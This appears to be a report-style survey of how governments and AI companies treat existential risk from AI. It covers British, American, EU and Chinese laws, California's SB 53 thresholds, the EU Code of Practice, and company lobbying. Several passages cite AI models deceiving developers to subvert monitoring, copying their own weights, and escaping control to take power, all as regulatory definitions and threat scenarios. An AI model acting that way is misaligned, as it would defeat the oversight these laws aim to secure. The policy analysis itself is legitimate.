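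Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, announced the dates in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he urged governments to recognise the threats from AI, including arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty governments that promotes human rights on the internet, so his list is only a rough guide to Switzerland's own agenda.

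## National and regional laws and strategies

Courts cannot enforce a summit declaration. To bind an AI developer, a government must pass a law or use its existing powers, and then specify what the developer has to do and when. Few official texts written since 2016 do this. The texts with the most alarming language mostly require nothing of companies, while those backed by fines tend to use milder language and include specific numbers.

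### Britain

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, fourteen months before the release of ChatGPT, said that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The statement comes near the end of a chapter mostly about technical standards, audits and the overlapping remits of regulators, and the next paragraph discusses dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. Two of the chapter's ten promised actions addressed the long-term risk. Officials would coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety and work with defence staff and researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks", but neither action required companies to do anything.

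This passage made the concern part of official British policy 20 months before the extinction statement, under an earlier prime minister than Rishi Sunak, who quoted the statement in 2023. A white paper on regulation in March 2023 also mentioned existential risk from AGI, as an example of a low-probability, high-impact danger, but left AI to existing regulators.

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding, partly to develop Britain's own ability to build large models. By September ministers had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its staff were preparing to test models made by others. In November it became the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and included loss of control among the subjects it would study. The institute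 was not a regulator. It tested models by voluntary agreement with their developers and had no power to stop a release.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not deal with freedom of speech or bias, a central concern of AI ethics. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. He was largely right about extreme risks, since in July it launched a £15 million research fund on keeping advanced AI under human control. The new name is therefore poor evidence that British officials had stopped worrying about loss of control.

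In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised binding legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### The United States, 2016 to 2025

American officials were at first unconvinced that existential risk should shape policy. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House committee on technology concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The committee agreed with most industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and thought the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems.

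In December 2022 Congress defined existential risk in a law about disaster planning, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which passed as part of the annual defence bill. The Act defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which leaves out the other half of Bostrom's concept, lost potential. Sundaram and Mani (2025) quote the Act's examples of threats in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review prepared for the UN's disaster agency. The examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and threats "arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", but not AI by name. Sundaram and Mani could not tell how legislators had chosen them. The Act requires federal agencies to assess such threats and plan for them, but it creates no duties for the people who build AI. RAND wrote the first assessment in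 2024, and it covered AI.

The first of eight principles in President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was that AI "must be safe and secure" (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined a class of dangerous models as those that might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report the training, the measures protecting the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry.

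Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and its reporting duty lapsed. Three days later he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", in an order published in the Federal Register (2025). CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* reproduces another part of the same order, in which Trump told officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order.

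In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre continued to test models under voluntary agreements with developers, but its new instructions were to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This focus is a problem for anyone worried about a future superintelligence, because nobody can demonstrate how a system that does not yet exist would behave.

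### How legislators put numbers on a catastrophe

Courts usually deal with a harm after it has happened, which would be too late in the case of extinction. Legislators who want to act sooner need rules that apply before anyone knows how dangerous the next model will be. Lawmakers in California and New York have written rules that combine a measure of computing power, a figure for casualties or damage, a duty to report incidents, and a requirement that developers write a safety plan.

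Computing power determines which developers the law covers. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token (a piece of text it learns from). For a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

- 6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but just below California's threshold of 10^26. California also counts later training of the same model, so fine-tuning it with another 2 × 10^25 operations would make it subject to California's law.

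A developer can calculate how much computing a training run will use before it starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. But the amount of computing doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. As methods improve, developers can achieve the same abilities with less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss models that legislators meant to cover. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

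California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, the first law of its kind in the country according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025.

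| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million |
| Harm in people | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 100 or more killed or seriously injured |
| Harm in money | $500 million | More than $1 billion | $1 billion |
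| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations |

The three texts describe rather similar disasters but differ much more in what they require of developers. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 does not ban such releases. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million but kept the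 72-hour deadline.

What the casualty thresholds cover also depends on how closely the developer must be connected to the harm. In California, a model need only "materially contribute" to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the RAISE Act, as proposed, was narrower, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 1% chance of killing everyone would presumably fail that test, even though it would be an enormous risk.

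### What SB 53 requires

The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that five to eight companies qualified, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text of the law.

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

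California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and that some reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public. This is the clearest case of the developers' own approach to existential risk passing into law. Anthropic invented its thresholds in 2023, and 16 companies promised something similar in Seoul. From 2026, California's attorney general could sue a company for breaking its own framework.

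But companies still write their own rules, and the state neither sets a capability threshold nor approves their frameworks. A developer can remove a promise, such as Anthropic's former pledge to pause, without permission, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or national security. Incident reports stay confidential, and the public gets an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which these duties begin, so bad publicity may well be the greater deterrent.

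### Which existential scenarios California's definition covers

Summaries of the law's central definition are often slightly wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's figure is "50 or more" people, and Brookings refers only to deaths. In the enacted text, a "catastrophic risk" has to meet all of these conditions:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material", and the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm.
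2. The harm is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Falls in share prices do not count.
3. The harm arises from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

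Applied to the scenarios that worry researchers, the definition gives uneven results.

| Scenario | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model's expert help to start a pandemic that kills everyone | Yes | Weapon, and far more than 50 deaths |
| A superintelligence escapes its developer and kills everyone | Yes, if it happens in one incident | Evading control |
| Hackers use a model to bring down power grids | Only if the model acts without meaningful oversight | A cyberattack under close human direction does not qualify |
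| An escaped system takes power and keeps people alive and comfortable | Probably not | Perhaps no casualties or lost property |
| A dictator rules permanently through obedient AI | No | The model is under its user's control |
| People hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back | No | No single incident |

The definition covers sudden extinction fairly well but covers most of the other half of Bostrom's concept, the loss of humanity's potential, badly. The developers' own policies have a similar gap, which is unsurprising because the law is modelled on them. The exclusion of "lawful activity of the federal government" widens the gap, because a government acting with legal authority is the most plausible source of a permanent tyranny.

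During drafting, legislators broadened the law by lowering the threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, as two successive California Assembly analyses show. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators kept only the single incident, which narrowed the law, so a model that caused a thousand separate accidents, each killing ten people, might never meet the definition.

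Because the threshold is so low, nobody has to prove that extinction is plausible. A biologist who fears a local outbreak and a philosopher who fears the end of the species can support the same rule. The drawback is that the law puts 51 deaths and eight billion in the same category, with the same maximum fine, so it does not reflect Parfit's distinction between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone.

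The law's closest parallel to the "treacherous turn" in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is in its definition of a "critical safety incident". A developer must report within 15 days if a model deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The duty does not apply to deception during a test designed to provoke it, and it depends on the developer detecting the deception.

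### The European Union's "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added some after ChatGPT's release. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that affects the European market through their reach, or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category, though its provider may argue otherwise.

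This definition is broader than California's because it includes fundamental rights, so a discriminatory model used by millions of people might qualify. It is also vaguer because it sets no minimum number of victims. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reviewed academic papers to see what the term could cover and identified 13 categories, from environmental harm to loss of control. One of the papers it excluded was *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, which addresses the philosophers' debate over whether a superintelligence could have any goal. The stated reason was that the paper "Did not discuss risks".

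Extreme risk appears more openly in recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It attributes this concern to "international approaches", and the same phrase appears in the Bletchley Declaration, signed while the Act was still under negotiation. But the largest harm the recital describes is a chain reaction affecting "an entire city", which is far short of extinction, and recitals only help courts interpret a law and create no duties themselves.

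The duties are in Article 55. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. It names four risks that every signatory must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

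The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Nearly all of these terms come from AI safety. The first draft, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination. The final Code requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but discrimination is no longer on the compulsory list. People who believe that a focus on extreme risks draws attention away from present harms can fairly cite this change, although other parts of the Act deal with discrimination.

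Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, the company has five days to report it. Developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

These obligations began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market when the obligations began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not have to mention extinction when it withdraws a dangerous model. California's attorney general has no power to withdraw models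 under SB 53.

### China

China's binding rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, mostly cover illegal content, discrimination, personal data and the registration of services. Official guidance has been more direct about the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warned that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, published a year later, made preventing loss of control a principle and referred to risks that could threaten human survival and development.

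This passage is stronger than anything in the summit declarations that China signed, and it comes close to Bostrom's definition. But it is advice from a standards body, and developers can ignore it without breaking the law. Such frameworks can guide later technical standards and rules, so they carry more weight than a speech. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the distinction that ministers drew when they renamed Britain's institute is hard to express in a Chinese official document.

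### Counting the risks in policy documents

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China with 16 company policies and found 314 distinct kinds of risk. It sorted these into four broad groups: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. These are divided into 16 narrower groups, none named for extinction or loss of control. Most concern harmful content, crime, discrimination or privacy.

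That result depends heavily on the sample. The sample included the EU's data protection law, written before modern chatbots existed, and China's security requirements for generative AI services, which mostly concern content. The EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 came too late to be included, and either would have added loss of control to the risks covered. Counting categories also gives a passing mention in a strategy the same weight as a duty backed by fines.

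AGORA offers a much larger collection, and its editors tag each document by the risks and governance methods it covers. Anyone counting the tags should first check whether they have been fully reviewed, since a second editor had not yet reviewed those on the archive's copy of SB 53. Word counts avoid this problem but can miss relevant laws. SB 53 is one of the few laws that require companies to do something about existential risk, yet a search for that term would not find it. The law contains "catastrophic risk" about thirty times and "loss of control" three times, but never "existential" or "extinction".

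### Washington in 2026

An order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 also does not mention existential risk, and its subject matter gives it less reason to. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, does not contain the word "safety" and uses "risk" only in "insider-risk", a term for threats from a company's own staff. The order tells the National Security Agency to use classified tests to set a threshold based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

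This order selects models by what they can do, which is a better test than the one in Biden's order, how much computing went into them. But it requires less of developers, because participation is voluntary and the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licences. It also would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers. Officials finalised the arrangements in August without publishing them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

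Members of Congress made several proposals on AI but agreed on little. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as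 elusive, with Trump still opposed to regulation.

Trump preferred a promise, and on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord covers alignment, which Trump's June order had left out, and he signed it after repealing the previous reporting duty.

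The accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Their promises were weaker in substance than those made by 16 companies in Seoul two years earlier, because nothing in the four layers commits anyone to hold back a model whose risks are intolerable.

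On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The new term did not change any developer's obligations. An executive order cannot amend a statute, and Trump also asked Congress to adopt the term. Unless it does, the legal definition published by GovInfo still refers to "artificial intelligence" and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition includes spam filters, so American officials may now have to call them "Super Intelligence", although Bostrom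 used "superintelligence" for a machine that might end human history.

The Senate draft reported in mid-September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block a release would go beyond anything in California's SB 53. The draft would also override state AI laws, and California's legislators had already written SB 53 so that it ceases to apply wherever federal law pre-empts it.

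## How the companies' conduct compares with their words

Several of the companies that warn of catastrophe have lobbied against laws meant to prevent one. One explanation is that their leaders never meant the warnings. Such warnings make AI sound powerful, attract investors, invite rules the companies can shape and draw attention away from harms they might have to pay for now. Another explanation is that the leaders do believe in the danger but give in to competitive pressure. The two explanations predict different behaviour, at least when acting on a warning would be against a company's interests.

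### The case that the warnings serve the companies

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has made the fullest version of the argument. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with the American tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research rather than fight the evidence on smoking directly. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking about an enormous future danger, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the technology's makers can control it. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He thinks executives more likely noticed in 2023 how well the story worked than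 agreed on it in secret.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that a warning about extinction does no harm to profits if AI stays under control, and that profits no longer matter if AI escapes control and kills everyone. A company can therefore fund safety research and look responsible without putting its present business at risk. Loi and his colleagues, who also write for AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but object to the weight those risks receive.

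AI ethics scholars such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru made similar complaints in 2023. Some critics use the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's sales claims as warnings. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records the further charge that talk of extinction helps companies recruit. People with very different politics have said much the same. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Yann LeCun had made a similar accusation against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic while working for Meta, which gave its models away and would have suffered under strict licensing.

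If these critics are right, we would expect companies to start issuing warnings once they have something to sell or a regulator to fear. We would also expect them to welcome rules that are distant, voluntary or hard on newcomers, to resist rules that would bind them soon, and to give up very little in response to the danger they describe.

### The case that they mean it

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compared what technology executives had said about extinction. He reasoned that if such talk served the industry, the richest companies should do the most of it, but their leaders had mostly played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's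 book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Lovely's comparison is strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were young and needed investors and recruits far more than Microsoft did. A warning might help a start-up seem important even if it would alarm Microsoft's customers.

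Someone who sincerely believes that AI poses an existential risk may still build it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that staying out would leave the technology to authoritarian powers and deprive people of its benefits, while building it too fast would be reckless. Amodei says Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. However, accusations of hype do little harm to a company whose sales are growing.

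In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026), the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances" that seem to force them into it. On this view, someone who believes AI is dangerous but builds it anyway should push hard for rules that bind every developer, including their own company. A company's lobbying is therefore a better test of the two explanations than its decision to build AI.

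### Before there was anything to sell

The earliest warnings are strong evidence of sincerity. Shane Legg discussed extinction with LessWrong readers in 2011, when DeepMind had no product, and Sam Altman published his fears ten months before he helped found OpenAI. In June 2015 Altman said publicly that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei joined the field in 2014, hoping to speed up medical research. He dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, when he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, five years before he had a company of his own to promote.

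The comparison with tobacco fails here because OpenAI's founders were more alarmed in private than in their launch announcement, as emails released in Musk's lawsuit show. Tobacco companies publicly denied dangers that they accepted in internal papers, which came out through lawsuits in the 1990s. The OpenAI emails do not establish why the same people spoke so openly about extinction in 2023, when they had a popular product and the EU was writing its AI Act. Nobody has published a comparable set of emails about lobbying from that year.

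Kayser-Bril's account of 2023 also has some factual problems. He finds it telling that no executive who called for a moratorium in March observed one, but Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had not signed the letter calling for it. He says that no official document before 2023 listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. That may be true of the American and European documents he cites, but White House officials had considered superintelligence in 2016 and dismissed it, and the British government promised in its 2021 strategy to take the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. If the warnings were meant to protect companies from the AI Act, they did not work very well. The final Act was stricter on general-purpose models than the original proposal, and its Code of Practice covers loss of control.

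Executives have spoken more cautiously about extinction as their companies have grown. Altman said shortly before his dismissal in November 2023 that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and in an essay the following September the only drawback of AI he specified was disruption to jobs. In September 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on television whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject, according to So8res. If such warnings were simply good advertising, these executives should have made more of them as the stakes rose. A large company may gain more from reassurance, but if self-interest explains both the warnings and their absence, that explanation is very hard to test.

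That same month, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Altman replied in a post that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He also promised to copy Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

### What the companies did about the bills

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. His testimony is consistent with wanting to prevent extinction, but also with wanting to keep out competitors, because licences would probably have favoured OpenAI, which could afford the paperwork. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring official approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI was by then larger and better able to bear the cost of a licence, so neither motive easily explains the change. He seems to have supported licensing while Congress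 was sympathetic and dropped it when Washington turned towards competition with China.

California's bills made the companies choose. The table covers the two state bills and the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | EU Code of Practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked the state to treat companies that follow the EU code as compliant | Signed |
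| Anthropic | Mildly favourable after amendments | Endorsed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse; a trade group it helps to fund opposed the bill | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it, then called the law a positive step | Refused |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He thought Congress should deal with the most serious risks. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. Congress had no comparable law in preparation, so leaving the matter to Congress meant having no such law, at least for some time. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was "on the table".

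Anthropic's conduct is harder to judge. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop most of the state's power to act before a disaster and to rely on the threat of penalties afterwards. Companies facing regulation often take this position, but it fits badly with a fear of extinction, since no one would be left to impose the penalties. Legislators accepted some of the changes, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Musk also supported the bill, which would have applied to his company xAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading developers signed a letter in favour, some against their employer's position.

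SB 53 does little to support the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, because the law's main duties fall only on large developers. But Anthropic had to change little to comply, since it already published most of what the law requires, and the law made its rivals publish it too. Its endorsement is therefore consistent with either a belief in the danger or a wish only to hinder competitors.

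The companies divided over the EU code much as their leaders had over the 2023 extinction statement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta did not. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers extreme risks, and not those on transparency and copyright. This fits Musk's stated fears, though it also let xAI avoid commitments on copyright, which is a present liability. OpenAI and Google joined Meta in opposing SB 1047, even though their leaders had signed the extinction statement. The two measures differed in that a company could decline the EU code and comply with the AI Act in some other way, while SB 1047 would have allowed California to penalise it.

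OpenAI had also lobbied on the AI Act. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that the company had told European officials in 2022, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", and had argued against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default. In May 2023 Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the remark within days. In the same week he and his colleagues proposed an international authority to prevent existential risk. Unlike the Act, the proposal left existing products largely alone, which is the pattern Loi and his colleagues would expect.

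### A leaked bill

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see its proposals as a bill. Cimino added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz accepted that a draft bill is a request and need not be a company's ideal, but he thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would open with such weak terms so late in the year.

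Mowshowitz's main objection in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) was that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas, as Lotz reports. Either the criticism changed the company's position or its lobbyists had been asking for something its chief executive did not want. Either way, the private draft was weaker than the public essay, whereas in 2015 the private emails had been more alarmed than the public announcement.

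### Political money

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who want a light national framework in place of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a law about catastrophic risk. Brockman had signed OpenAI's founding announcement and the 2023 proposal to reduce existential risk, yet he helped fund the effort to defeat Bores, using his own money rather than OpenAI's.

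Meta set up political funds of its own in 2025 and, according to The New York Times, planned to spend $65 million on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The gift is better evidence of conviction than an essay because it supported rules that Anthropic would have to obey and angered an administration that buys AI. It was less than a fifth of Leading the Future's initial funding. Anthropic may also have hoped that the rules would slow its competitors, but a company sincerely worried about AI risk would hope for that too.

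### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023 tested how much the Charter's duty to humanity mattered in practice at OpenAI. Four of the six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, removed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave the public almost no further explanation.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. In their letter, they said the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and they cited this as proof of incompetence. But the directors' statement is a fair reading of the Charter, in which OpenAI had offered to abandon its main project in favour of a safer rival. The directors also discussed a merger with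 Anthropic that weekend, as Sutskever testified in 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. The talks failed, and by 22 November Altman was set to return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

The crisis was not simply a contest between safety and profit. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for three days during it, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. The employees' signatures don't prove greed either. A pending sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion might have collapsed, but many of the staff may have honestly thought that Altman served the mission better than directors who would not explain themselves.

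The crisis showed the limits of the directors' power to enforce the duty to humanity. They could legally put the mission ahead of the company, but once the staff could take their knowledge to Microsoft, doing so would have left the non-profit in charge of a laboratory with no staff. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

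### Resignations and dismissals

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI promised it, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests. This is among the clearest broken promises, because OpenAI had committed to a specific number and the team needed computers that OpenAI also needed for its products.

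In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Amodei suggested in the Cooper interview that Coxon was mainly worried about other developers, but Coxon denied this almost immediately. Nolan reports that more than a hundred people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

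OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information and denied that their safety concerns played any part in the dismissals. The three rejected this account. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages.

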